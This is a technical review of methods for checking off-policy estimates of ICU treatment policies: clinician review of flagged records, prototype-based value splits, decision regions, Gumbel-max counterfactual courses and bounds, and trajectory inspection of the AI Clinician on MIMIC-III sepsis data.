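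An intensivist studying a flagged case would probably do better than the later reviewer did. The reviewer spent a median of 25 seconds on each operation, and the system stored the median for each minute, so a disturbed signal could still produce a correct value. Extreme readings should also be easier to recognise. But the 75 rejections are a problem for anyone correcting past records, because a reading can look wrong in the chart when nobody beside the patient noticed a fault. The reviewer caught 20 of the 37 readings affected by a pressure sensor at the wrong height, but only 3 of the 23 affected by movement or other sensor problems.

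About 2% of the readings in Pasma and colleagues' data were false. If 2% of the 6,863 transitions in the hypotension study contained a false reading, about 140 transitions would be affected, but the researchers corrected only one low reading. The rate in intensive care could be quite different.

Part of the difficulty is missing context. *What is new in hemodynamic monitoring and management?*, a review that discusses the operating-room study, suggests that false readings may be impossible to remove reliably from large past datasets, because most don't record the clinical context. The physician judging alarms in *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems* had video of the patient and the monitors, but the hypotension charts contained only three clinical measurements and the treatments.

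An easy improvement would be to let reviewers say that they don't know. Hravnak, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Machine learning can classify vital sign alerts as real or artifact*, had a committee of four experts label alerts as real, false or impossible to classify. With that option, a researcher could compute the policy's value with and without the records that reviewers couldn't judge. Mixing unflagged transitions into the list, without telling reviewers which ones they are, would also help. If reviewers rejected ordinary records nearly as often as flagged ones, a researcher could learn little about the estimate from the rejections.

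### Rare responses and confounded ones

Suppose 20 similar patients received a treatment that the policy recommends, and 19 survived (scored 1) while one died (scored 0). The average is 0.95. Removing the record of the death raises the average to 1, a change of 5.3%, so the method flags that record. Because death was not the likely result of the treatment, a reviewer who applies the definition of "representative" literally will reject the record. The estimated risk of death is then zero, although the true risk may well be 5%.

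It would be better to ask whether the reviewer would expect such an outcome in about one of 20 similar patients. To answer, the reviewer needs to know how many similar transitions share the prediction. If there are no others, this one death makes the predicted return 0, and the reviewer can accept the record as genuine but reject the prediction that every such patient will die.

A typical record can also mislead. Suppose doctors gave high doses of norepinephrine mainly to patients with cold, mottled skin, a sign of failing circulation that isn't among the 29 variables. Many of these patients died. An intensivist would recognise a flagged death after a high dose as typical because she has seen many like it. But doctors chose doses for the patients she has seen in the same way as for the patients in the data. To estimate the policy's value, researchers need to know what would happen if everyone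 with those 29 values received the high dose, including patients with warm skin. Her approval confirms that the record is realistic but doesn't remove the confounding. Errors that affect many records are similarly hard to catch by reviewing single cases.

### Review alongside error bounds

Gottesman and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They present expert review as a complement to error bounds because the bounds depend on assumptions that the data alone can't verify. They add that messy real-world problems may never have enough data, and that experts will have to help put any decision aid into practice anyway.

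That is a reasonable defence, but bootstrapping the corrected data doesn't account for the chance that the intensivist was wrong. If a researcher corrects the low reading to 80 mmHg, every resample that includes the patient treats 80 as a measured value. The researcher could instead report the estimate and its interval three times, with the original reading, with the correction and with the transition removed. If the policy beats the doctors in only one of the three, the claimed improvement depends on how the intensivist judged a single blood-pressure reading.

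## Prototype patients that describe which groups drive an estimate

A clinician can approve every flagged record individually and still miss a fault in the mix of patients behind the estimate. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) starts from a result that suggests such a fault. On sepsis records from MIMIC-III, importance sampling rated both the AI Clinician and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above the care patients actually received. Hardly any intensivist would believe that withholding these treatments from everyone is better, which casts doubt on the AI Clinician's rating too, since it came from the same method and records.

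### Why a list of heavily weighted patients doesn't help

An invented dataset shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 800 are mildly ill and 200 severely ill. Doctors leave 30% of the mild patients untreated for their whole stay, but only 0.2% of the severe patients. Mild patients have a 95% survival rate with or without treatment, while 60% of severe patients survive under the doctors' care. With survival scored as +100 and death as −100, the doctors' average is 76. If only 20% of severe patients would survive untreated, the true value of never treating anyone is 60.

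The data should contain about 240 untreated mild patients, each with a weight of $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$. The expected number of untreated severe patients is 0.4, and the chance of having none is about two in three. If there are none, WIS averages the 240 mild patients and gives 90, so never treating anyone appears to beat the doctors by 14 points when it is really 16 points worse.

None of the earlier diagnostics would detect this. The effective sample size is 240, which is high for a sepsis study. All patients have equal weight, and removing one of the deaths changes the estimate by less than 1%. Every chart is genuine. A reviewer would have to notice that severely ill patients are missing from the list.

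Matsson and Johansson warn in the published version of *Case-based off-policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2022) that inspecting the weights may not be enough to show which kinds of patients the policies treat differently. They want a diagnostic that shows which observations contribute to the estimate, where overlap fails, and where the new policy's advantage comes from. In the invented data, only untreated mild patients contribute, overlap fails for severe patients, and the policy's advantage comes from leaving them out.

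### A behaviour policy built from real patients

Importance sampling needs a model of the doctors' choices, so Matsson and Johansson build one that also sorts patients into groups. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, turns a patient's history up to the current step into a short list of numbers. The model compares that list with the lists for a few prototypes, each of which is the history of one real patient in the training data up to a particular step.

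Write $h$ for a patient's history and $s_j(h)$ for its similarity to prototype $j$. The model predicts the doctors' treatment from a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$\hat\pi_b(a \mid h) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_j \theta_{aj}\, s_j(h)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\sum_j \theta_{a'j}\, s_j(h)\right)}$$

The coefficient $\theta_{aj}$ is large when doctors often gave treatment $a$ to patients like prototype $j$. To keep each prediction easy to explain, the model can use only the $q$ most similar prototypes. With $q = 2$, an analyst can trace a predicted vasopressor dose to two patients.

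The model learns the prototypes during training by finding positions among the encoded histories that help predict the doctors' choices. A penalty encourages the histories to form clusters, each with its own prototype, and every prototype ends up at the position of a real history. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, describes the number of prototypes as a compromise. The model needs enough of them to describe practice accurately, but few enough that people will read them all.

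### Splitting the value

The similarities also give the probability that a patient belongs to each prototype's group:

$$p(j \mid h) = \frac{s_j(h)}{\sum_k s_k(h)}$$

A patient with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two prototypes, and none to the others, belongs 75% to the first group and 25% to the second. The policy's value is then a sum over groups:

$$V = \sum_j p_{\pi_e}(j)\, V_j$$

Here $p_{\pi_e}(j)$ is the share of patients in group $j$ under the evaluation policy, and $V_j$ is their average return from the step where the split is made. Matsson defines this split for any step of the stay. A split at a later step leaves out rewards already received, so it matches the total return only when there were no earlier rewards. Splitting at the first step avoids this problem.

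For WIS, each patient's weighted return is divided among the groups:

$$\hat C_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p(j \mid h_i)\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \sum_j \hat C_j = \hat V_{\text{WIS}}$$

The parts add up exactly because each patient's group probabilities sum to 1. In the invented sepsis data, if prototypes separate mild from severe patients, the split looks like this:

| Group | Share of patients | Doctors' part of the value | Share of weight when never treating | Never-treat part of the value |
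|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 72 | 100% | 90 |
| Severe | 20% | 4 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 76 | 100% | 90 |

Mild patients have an average return of 90 under both policies, and their part of the value is 18 points larger only because they have all the weight. A clinician who saw only the two columns of values might conclude that these patients benefit from going untreated. Comparing the two columns of shares reveals the error. A policy can't change who arrives in intensive care, so at the first step each group's share of the weight should be close to its share of patients. Where the shares differ widely, the estimate describes a different population from the one the policy would treat.

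A researcher can remove this distortion by weighting each group's average return by the group's real share of patients. That is impossible in this example because no severe patient went untreated. The data support an estimated value of 90 for mild patients but no estimate for severe ones.

### What the sepsis prototypes look like

In the MIMIC-III experiment, Matsson and Johansson used ten prototypes and based each prediction on the two most similar. They repeated the value estimates 100 times and compared the prototype model with logistic regression, a random forest and ordinary neural networks. Matsson concludes that about ten prototypes are enough to model the doctors' choices accurately and two or three per prediction are usually enough.

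Each prototype comes with charts of heart rate, mean blood pressure, treatments and the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. Prototype 5 has a fast heart rate, low blood pressure and a high SOFA score, and received aggressive treatment. Prototype 7 is much healthier and received low doses.

At the first step, every patient most closely resembles either prototype 7 or prototype 9. For a patient like prototype 9, the model gives every fluid dose the same probability, so the doctors' records show no clear preference among doses. The AI Clinician recommends vasopressors for such patients more often than the doctors gave them. Matsson suggests that this may violate overlap and that a domain expert should assess whether it is medically sound. When the AI Clinician's estimated value is split by prototype, the part from prototype 9 also varies more than the part from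 prototype 7. An analyst can therefore tell a clinician that the estimate is least certain for patients who arrive in a condition where the AI Clinician would start vasopressors and doctors usually wouldn't.

The prototypes also suggest why the never-treat policy scores well. Patients like prototype 7 received little treatment, so their records can be used to estimate the value of giving none. Patients like prototype 5 received aggressive treatment, so their records are of little use for this. Most of the weight for the never-treat policy should therefore fall on healthier patients like prototype 7, as in the invented data.

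The two policies already differ so much at the first step that estimating the AI Clinician's value for a whole stay is difficult. *Prototype-Based Off-Policy Evaluation*, Matsson's poster on the same work, evaluates a narrower policy that follows the AI Clinician for the first step only and then returns to the doctors' choices. Each patient's weight is then a single ratio, which makes the estimate less variable. In this test, no type of patient benefited greatly from following the AI Clinician at the onset of sepsis.

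This is more believable than an estimate of the full policy's value from a handful of long stays, but it covers only one four-hour decision, which may have little effect on survival even if the policy is good. Because nearly everyone is assigned to one of two prototypes at the first step, the average could also hide a small group that the policy helps or harms.

### The error that prototypes add

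A model that must describe every patient through ten others will get some probabilities wrong, and importance sampling multiplies those errors. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) tested this in a simple navigation problem and found that a badly calibrated behaviour policy can make the estimated value highly inaccurate. (A model is well calibrated if, when it gives a treatment a probability of 20%, doctors choose that treatment about 20% of the time.) If a model underestimates the probability of the treatment a patient received by 10% at every step, that patient's weight after eighteen steps is $(1/0.9)^{18} \approx 6.7$ times too large.

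Nobody knows the true probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices in MIMIC-III, so Matsson and Johansson measured the added error in a sepsis simulator. They computed the best policy for the simulated patients and generated patient records with it as the doctors' policy. They trained prototype models and an ordinary neural network on these records and compared the resulting weights with the correct ones. The evaluation policy cancels out of this comparison, so the result doesn't depend on which policy is evaluated.

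The prototype models added more error to the weights than the ordinary network did, and the error grew with the length of the stay. The error in the estimated value was 0.40 for the network and 0.46, or 15% higher, for the model with 10 prototypes and two per prediction, so most of the error was present without prototypes. The extra error could be larger on real records, because the simulator is much simpler than intensive care and its simulated doctors follow one consistent policy.

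Matsson advises using prototypes mainly for diagnosis and, if necessary, fitting a more accurate behaviour model for the weights. The parts of the split still add up to the total when the weights come from another model, because only the group probabilities have to sum to 1. Researchers who do this should check that the two models roughly agree within each group. Otherwise, the doctors' choices shown to the clinician would differ from the ones that produced the weights.

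### Contexts in which clinicians disagree

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) also reduce the records to a few groups, but they look only for situations in which doctors treated similar patients differently. In those situations, a policy can recommend one treatment over another, and the records contain patients who received each.

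The study used 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into hours, with four treatment options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. A program learned how much each patient measurement should count towards similarity by trying to predict what the doctors did. It then used this similarity measure to find close neighbours for each moment of low blood pressure. If at least 20 neighbours had received each of two or more options, that moment became a decision point. Grouping similar decision points reduced 102,844 moments to 19 "decision regions". The learned policy chooses among treatments only inside these regions and follows usual practice elsewhere.

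The importance weights stay moderate because there are few decisions and each has support in the data. The three learned policies had effective sample sizes of 705, 771 and 785, against 1,000 for current practice. The weighted importance sampling score was −0.67 for current practice and −0.30 for the policy trained to maximise survival. That policy's reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so an average can't be negative. The scores must be on some other scale, so a gain of 0.37 doesn't mean 37 more survivors per hundred patients.

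During development, clinicians added variables, and their feedback led the researchers to concentrate on patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. The estimated gain over current practice rose from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37 in the final one. Their advice may have produced better groups, but a higher estimate alone isn't enough to establish that.

A clinician can inspect all 19 regions on one page, and some recommendations look wrong. In region 6, patients had already received large amounts of fluid and vasopressors and were on high oxygen, so doctors may have withheld fluid to protect their lungs. The learned policy recommends more of both fluid and vasopressors. In regions 17 and 18, which contain the most severe hypotension, two of the three policies recommend no treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be likely to die whatever doctors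 do. Alternatively, doctors may have withheld treatment for reasons missing from the data, the same kind of problem that makes a policy of never treating look good.

The way the records are condensed may also favour withholding treatment. The researchers merged consecutive hours in one region into a single visit and combined all treatments given during it. A patient whose blood pressure recovers within an hour may leave the region before anyone starts a drug, and the visit counts as "no treatment". A patient who stays for six hours has more time to receive both fluids and vasopressors. The untreated visits would therefore include more quick recoveries, and the policy would be learned as if withholding treatment had caused them.

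### Keeping the policy close to common practice

The never-treat result depends on choices that doctors rarely made for severe patients. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* proposes ruling out such choices when constructing the policy. A decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, estimates how often doctors chose each treatment in each group. The new policy may use only the $k$ most common:

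$$\pi_e(a \mid s) = \frac{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)}{Z_k} \;\text{ if } a \text{ is among the } k \text{ most common, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$Z_k$ is the total probability of those $k$ treatments. Each permitted treatment has the same ratio, $\pi_e/\hat\pi_b = 1/Z_k$, so one rare matching choice can't greatly inflate a patient's weight. If the three most common treatments account for 80% of the doctors' choices at every step, about 26% of patients stay within them for six steps, and each of those patients has a weight of $1/0.8^6 \approx 3.8$.

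The proposal was tested on 11,482 MIMIC-III sepsis patients, using up to 24 hours of data in four-hour steps. Survival again scored +100 and death −100. The table gives averages over 50 random splits of the data.

| Policy | WIS estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Actual care | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment only | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 628.9 |
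| Best observed outcome among those three | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-network (a neural-network policy) | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Choosing treatments at random gets the highest score, but almost no patients support that estimate. The policy limited to the three most common treatments has far better support, but its gain of 3.5 points corresponds to fewer than two extra survivors per hundred patients. As with the blended policies in Beijing, staying close to what clinicians already do leaves little room for a large improvement.

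Even the small gain could come from confounding. Doctors may depart from the common choices when a patient deteriorates in a way the tree doesn't capture. Restricting the policy drops those patients from the estimate and shifts their weight to patients who seemed similar but were doing better. The risk is greater for the policy that picks the treatment with the best observed outcome, and the paper warns that unmeasured confounding could bias its value upwards. Restriction addresses missing support, but the estimate still depends on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

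### When the groups mislead

All three methods form groups using models trained to predict treatment, but two patients can receive the same treatment for opposite reasons. Doctors may withhold fluid from one patient because he is recovering and from another because her heart is failing and more fluid would harm her. If the model places them in one group and uses the recovering man as its prototype, a clinician who reads his chart will get the wrong idea of who is in the group. *Explaining a Reinforcement Learning Agent via Prototyping* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists defining similarity between situations and prototypes as one of the two main challenges for this kind of explanation.

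Grouping patients by treatment has a good statistical justification. If the recorded variables include all the confounders, comparing patients who had the same probability of each treatment removes confounding, even if the patients differ in other ways. The groups can therefore be suitable for calculating the average value even when their members are not clinically alike. But a clinician who has to say whether a policy is sensible for "patients like prototype 9" needs the members to resemble the prototype. A simple check would be to show a few randomly chosen members beside it. If the clinician would treat them very differently from the prototype, then the prototype misrepresents the group.

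The other danger is that a group's average can depend on one patient. Suppose group A has 70 patients, each with a weight of 1, and 63 of them survived. Group B has 11 patients. Ten have a weight of 1, and five of those survived. The eleventh survived and has a weight of 20. The average return is 80 in group A and 67 in group B, and the overall estimate is 76. Without the heavily weighted survivor, the overall estimate falls only to 70, but group B's average falls to 0. The effective sample size is about 21 for the whole dataset and 2.2 for group B.

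Each group therefore needs its own leave-one-out check and its own effective sample size, with $w_i\,p(j \mid h_i)$ as the weight of patient $i$. Matsson and Johansson plotted the spread over repeated estimates for each prototype, which gives some of this information. An analyst would see from the spread that group B has a problem, but couldn't identify the patient responsible.

None of these studies reports testing whether clinicians can use the groups to tell a sound estimate from a bad one. Matsson and Johansson report no test of their prototypes with clinicians. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used clinicians' feedback to build their regions, which is different from asking independent clinicians to judge the result. They also read the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the learned policy, to learn why. The notes contained plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated"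 but no reasons for the specific treatments, so other clinicians would have to guess the reasons from the chart.

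## Simulated patient courses read beside the medical record

A model-based estimate is an average over simulated patient courses, which a clinician can read much as she reads a chart. If the model is wrong about how patients respond to treatment, some of its courses should look wrong to someone who has treated such patients.

Researchers still score policies on simulated patient courses. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares sepsis policies by their average reward in 50 simulated runs, which start from the first states of MIMIC-III patients kept out of training. The review *Medical world models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate learned simulator can amplify bias, and argues that clinical plausibility should be one of the constraints on any policy learned from such a simulator.

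### Roll-outs and counterfactual courses

The invented patient with pneumonia received fluid and no vasopressor in her first four hours, and she got worse. Suppose that the evaluation policy would have started norepinephrine at once and that, according to the model, 50% of patients in her condition improve on fluid alone and 70% on early norepinephrine.

A roll-out does not use the patient's record after her first state. The program starts from that state, simulates giving norepinephrine and draws the next state from the model's probabilities. She improves in 70% of roll-outs, as does every other patient with the same first state.

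A counterfactual course takes her actual outcome into account. She got worse on fluid, which suggests that something the model treats as chance, such as an unusually aggressive infection, contributed. The program keeps that bad luck and changes only the treatment. Her chance of improving on norepinephrine then depends on how luck on norepinephrine relates to luck on fluid. The table shows three possibilities for 100 patients like her, of whom 50 improved on fluid and 50 got worse.

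| Assumption about chance | Worse on fluid, better on norepinephrine | Better on fluid, worse on norepinephrine | Total who improve on norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine harms nobody whom fluid helped | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Luck under the two treatments is unrelated | 35 | 15 | 70 |
| Norepinephrine helps everyone whom fluid failed | 50 | 30 | 70 |

The policy's value is the same in every row, but this patient's chance of improving is 40%, 70% or 100%, and the number of patients the policy would harm is 0, 15 or 30. Counterfactual courses require an assumption about which row is correct, while roll-outs don't because they don't use any particular patient's luck.

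### The Gumbel-max model

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) asked whether a learned policy would have saved patients who died or killed patients who lived. To answer this, they needed a rule for applying the same chance events under a different treatment when the patient can move to any of several states.

Their rule gives each possible next state $j$ a random number $g_j$, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the standard Gumbel. The patient moves to the state with the highest total:

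$$s' = \arg\max_j \left\{ \log P(j \mid s,a) + g_j \right\}, \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$$

where each $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Over many draws, this reproduces the model's transition probabilities exactly. The numbers $g_j$ stand for everything about the patient that the model treats as chance.

To simulate a counterfactual step, the program draws a set of $g_j$ and computes the totals using the probabilities for the treatment the patient actually received. It redraws the set until the winning state is the one the patient reached. (A faster method samples matching sets directly.) It then recomputes the totals with the same $g_j$ and the probabilities for the policy's treatment. Each step of the counterfactual course therefore reuses the chance events from the same step of the real stay. If the real patient died at step eight and the simulated one is still alive, there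 are no more chance events to reuse, so the rest of the course is an ordinary roll-out.

The rule satisfies a condition that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Write $p_i$ for the probability of state $i$ under the treatment the patient received and $p'_i$ for its probability under the alternative. If the patient reached state $i$, then

$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{she would not have reached } j \text{ under the alternative}$$

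Her next state can change from $i$ to $j$ only if the alternative treatment multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. With two outcomes, this condition is the first row of the table. Norepinephrine multiplies the chance of improving by 1.4 and the chance of getting worse by 0.6, so nobody who improved on fluid would get worse on norepinephrine.

### Why data can't confirm the assumption

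Oberst and Sontag illustrate the problem with an example that has four possible next states. Treatment A leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and treatment B with probabilities 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A patient received treatment A and reached state 2.

One possible mechanism divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal these probabilities, and the next state is the one whose segment contains a randomly chosen point. Under treatment B, this patient would certainly have reached state 3 if the segments were in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and state 4 if the order were 1, 2, 4, 3. Stability rules out state 3, because B makes that state less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Unlike either ordering, the Gumbel-max formula gives a 77% chance that she would still have reached state 2 and a 23% chance of state 4.

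All three mechanisms produce the same percentages under both treatments, so no dataset can show which one is correct. Even a randomised trial can't, because it measures how often each outcome follows each treatment, and nobody receives both treatments at the same moment with the same luck. Oberst and Sontag state that such assumptions can't be tested, and they justify stability because it fits intuition about causes.

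The intuition is reasonable when one treatment is simply stronger than the other. It is less convincing for a choice between fluid and vasopressors. A patient with a failing heart may do well on norepinephrine and badly on a large volume of fluid, and a dehydrated patient may do the reverse. If the recorded state doesn't distinguish these patients, the treatment that is better on average could still harm some of them.

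### Splitting a policy's gain among patients

Counterfactual courses divide the policy's predicted gain into one part per patient. Let $G^i$ be patient $i$'s actual return and $\bar G^{i}_{\text{cf}}$ the average return over her counterfactual courses. Then, if the model is right,

$$V(\pi_e) - V(\pi_b) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar G^{i}_{\text{cf}} - G^{i}\right)$$

A researcher can sort patients by the term in brackets and give a clinician the charts of those with the largest predicted benefit. These are usually not the patients with the most influence on the estimate. If hundreds of records share a prediction, removing one patient barely changes the estimate, even if the model predicts that the policy would have saved her.

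The split also depends on the untestable assumption. In the table above, the policy's gain is 20 extra patients who improve. Under stability, the whole gain comes from patients who got worse on fluid, and no patient is predicted to be harmed, so a reviewer looking for patients the policy would harm would have no records to read. In the third row, the same gain is the difference between 50 patients helped and 30 harmed.

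### The synthetic sepsis test

Oberst and Sontag tried the method on a simple sepsis simulator, where they could calculate the correct answers. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and one in five patients has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. The treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home, for a reward of +1, when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. A patient with three or more abnormal signs dies, for a reward of −1.

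The simulated doctors followed the best possible policy, except that they chose at random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag generated 1,000 stays of up to 20 steps, then withheld glucose and diabetes from the program that learned the model and the new policy. As they expected, the new policy did worse than the doctors. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions, including results when the program had every variable.

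| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | All variables visible |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual reward | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| WIS estimate for the new policy, training stays | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| WIS estimate, separate stays | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Model-based estimate | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| True value of the new policy | −0.27 | −0.19 |

The model-based estimate was the furthest from the true value, yet it appeared the most precise. Its 95% range across repetitions was 0.57 to 0.96, while the WIS range on the training stays was −0.42 to 0.99. Hidden variables can't fully explain the error, because the estimates were also too high when the program had access to every variable. The program had to learn about 1,440 states from 1,000 stays, so many of its transition counts must have been tiny.

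The counterfactual courses gave a similarly optimistic average. Splitting the predicted gain among patients doesn't correct that optimism, but it gives clinicians specific charts to check. Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual courses per patient and grouped the patients by their actual outcome and their most common counterfactual outcome. In 10% of the stays, the patient died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. If all of those patients had gone home instead, they would account for about 0.2 of the predicted gain of about 0.5.

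One of these patients had dangerously low glucose at four points during the stay, but the new policy would have stopped all treatment, and all five counterfactual courses ended in discharge. The model had learned that patients usually go home when heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen are normal and treatment stops. That held for most patients in the data, since few had abnormal glucose, but it was wrong for this one. A reviewer with the full chart could see the glucose readings that the model lacked.

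Ordinary roll-outs would probably have shown the same premature discharges. But counterfactual courses match the real stay exactly until the treatments differ, here at the second step, so a reviewer can see which change of treatment supposedly saved the patient. The test can't show how often reviewers would find such a fault, because no clinician took part and Oberst and Sontag knew which variables they had hidden.

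### Courses that drift away from the patient

A counterfactual course can stop depending on what happened to the real patient. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) show in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that this happens in the Gumbel-max model when the real and simulated patients can no longer reach any of the same next states. The observed outcome then gives no information about the $g_j$ for the states the simulated patient could reach, so the program draws from the model's ordinary probabilities. From that point the course is a roll-out, though on a chart it still looks like a continuation of this patient's course.

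Divergence between the simulated and recorded courses matters in intensive care because small differences in treatment accumulate over a stay. It also matters for rare treatments. If doctors gave a treatment six times to patients in a given condition, a model built from counts can move a patient in that condition to at most six next states. A chart could mark the step at which the two courses diverge, so that clinicians don't read the later simulated steps as evidence about this patient.

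Kazemi and colleagues instead remove treatments that would break the link between the simulated course and the real one. Because this can force the two to stay almost identical, they also offer a looser version in which the courses only have to share a possible next state at least once within a set number of steps. They acknowledge a trade-off between tailoring the course to the patient and achieving the best outcome.

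*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) limits the drift in a different way, by searching for treatment sequences that are close to the real one but could have improved the outcome. A short list of changes is easy for a clinician to assess. But the simulated courses also come from the Gumbel-max model, so the list might differ under another assumption about chance.

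### Bounds instead of one answer

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the single answer with the lowest and highest probability that any compatible mechanism allows. Without further assumptions, if the patient's actual next state had probability $p$, and a state has probability $q$ under the alternative treatment, the counterfactual probability of that state lies between

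$$\max\left(0, \frac{q - (1-p)}{p}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

For the invented patient, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, so her chance of improving on norepinephrine is between 40% and 100%.

Bounds like this are often too wide to be useful, especially over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add stability and a condition called counterfactual monotonicity. It requires that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely under the alternative treatment, and that seeing a possible outcome fail to happen can't make it more likely. Their formulas apply both conditions only to what happened to this patient, and give her a range of 40% to 70%. The Gumbel-max model also applies stability to the patients who improved on fluid, which leaves only 40%.

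They introduced the second condition because Gumbel-max can give odd results. In a toy example, a transition led to state 1, although states 0 and 2 had been equally likely alternatives. From another starting point, the model gave states 0 and 2 probabilities of 40% and 60%. Observing state 1 gives no reason to change those probabilities, but Gumbel-max changed them to 35% and 65%. The bounds for both states ran from 0% to 100% without assumptions and narrowed to exactly 40% and 60% with both conditions.

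On the sepsis simulator, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds for a single transition was 0.138 with both conditions and 0.140 with neither. So the extra assumptions did little there, and most of the width came from uncertainty about mechanisms. The choice of mechanism can also matter a lot. Lally and colleagues evaluated two counterfactual policies under the least favourable mechanism for each of 100 observed sepsis courses. The policy designed with the bounds averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for the one designed with Gumbel-max.

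Even these bounds assume that the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) removes that assumption by giving every transition probability a confidence interval and taking the widest counterfactual bounds that values in those intervals allow. It describes a sepsis model in which a different dose at one step seems to prevent a bad outcome. Under other transition probabilities that the data also support, the patient would have had the bad outcome whatever the dose at that step.

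They then look for the smallest number of treatment changes that reaches a target expected outcome under every compatible model. In their experiments on navigation problems, Gumbel-max often gave too small a number. A clinician shown such a result might conclude that one wrong dose caused a patient's death, when preventing it would have required changing two or three decisions.

This approach needs more data. Lally and colleagues estimated the intervals from 100,000 simulated courses, about five times the number of sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III, and the sepsis results were still more cautious than those obtained with known probabilities. Their method also assumes no unmeasured confounding. In Oberst and Sontag's test, bounds built on the model without glucose would have surrounded the model's value of 0.81, and the true value of −0.27 would have been far outside them.

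### Trajectory inspection on the AI Clinician

Ji and colleagues used plain roll-outs, which avoided the problem of mechanisms. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code on 20,090 real admissions from MIMIC-III, picked patients for whom the model or policy did something surprising, and compared the roll-outs with the patients' real courses and medical notes. They then tested each suspicion raised by these comparisons on the whole dataset.

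The code differed slightly from the published description. It covered 28 hours before and 52 hours after the onset of sepsis, instead of 24 and 48, and it used 47 variables instead of 48, leaving out an index of patients' other illnesses.

Ji and colleagues chose cases in two ways. To find surprisingly aggressive treatment, they looked for states in which doctors had given the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. They found 15 such states and examined one in which the policy recommended far more treatment than usual. To find surprisingly good outcomes, they simulated five roll-outs for each test patient and looked for starting states in which the simulated rewards were much higher than the real ones.

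### The patient recovering from heart surgery

Patients in the examined state had mostly normal measurements, apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. The state appeared 632 times in the training data. In 161 of those cases, doctors gave no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep an intravenous line open. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a combination doctors had chosen six times.

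One patient who passed through this state had come to intensive care after coronary bypass surgery. Her doctors started fluids and vasopressors about eight hours into the stay and had reduced or stopped them by hour 20. At about 12 hours, imaging showed signs of fluid in her lungs. Within a day she was off the ventilator, and her doctors were giving her diuretics. She left intensive care the day after surgery and went home four days later.

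Ji and colleagues started the roll-outs at hour 20. The policy restarted both treatments at larger doses, which would probably have made the fluid in her lungs worse. In two of the five roll-outs, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most of the five she left while still on the drug. Doctors normally stop vasopressors and watch the patient before discharge.

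Her simulated blood pressure also responded oddly to vasopressors. In the real stay, her blood pressure rose in the time step after she received one. In most roll-outs, it hardly moved. In one, she received a much larger dose at 32 to 36 hours, and her pressure didn't rise until 40 to 44 hours. This may be partly because the charts show each simulated vital sign as the median for the patient's state, so a rise that leaves her in the same state doesn't appear. But a model that can't represent the drug's main effect is unreliable for choosing a dose.

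### The patient with lung cancer

The second patient had collapsed and arrived with a large amount of fluid around his right lung. Doctors drained more than a litre, and his condition improved quickly. Tests then found a large stage IIIA lung tumour, which had also caused pneumonia. Doctors began reducing his vasopressors after 44 hours. Twelve days after the end of the recorded trajectory, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards.

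In all five roll-outs, the patient was alive at 90 days. Two roll-outs ended after four hours and another after twelve, although an average intensive-care stay lasts 3.3 days. The policy could change only his fluids and vasopressors, and neither treats a tumour. Ji and colleagues conclude that the predicted survival isn't credible. They also point out that the policy was rewarded for survival, while his doctors may already have been prioritising comfort.

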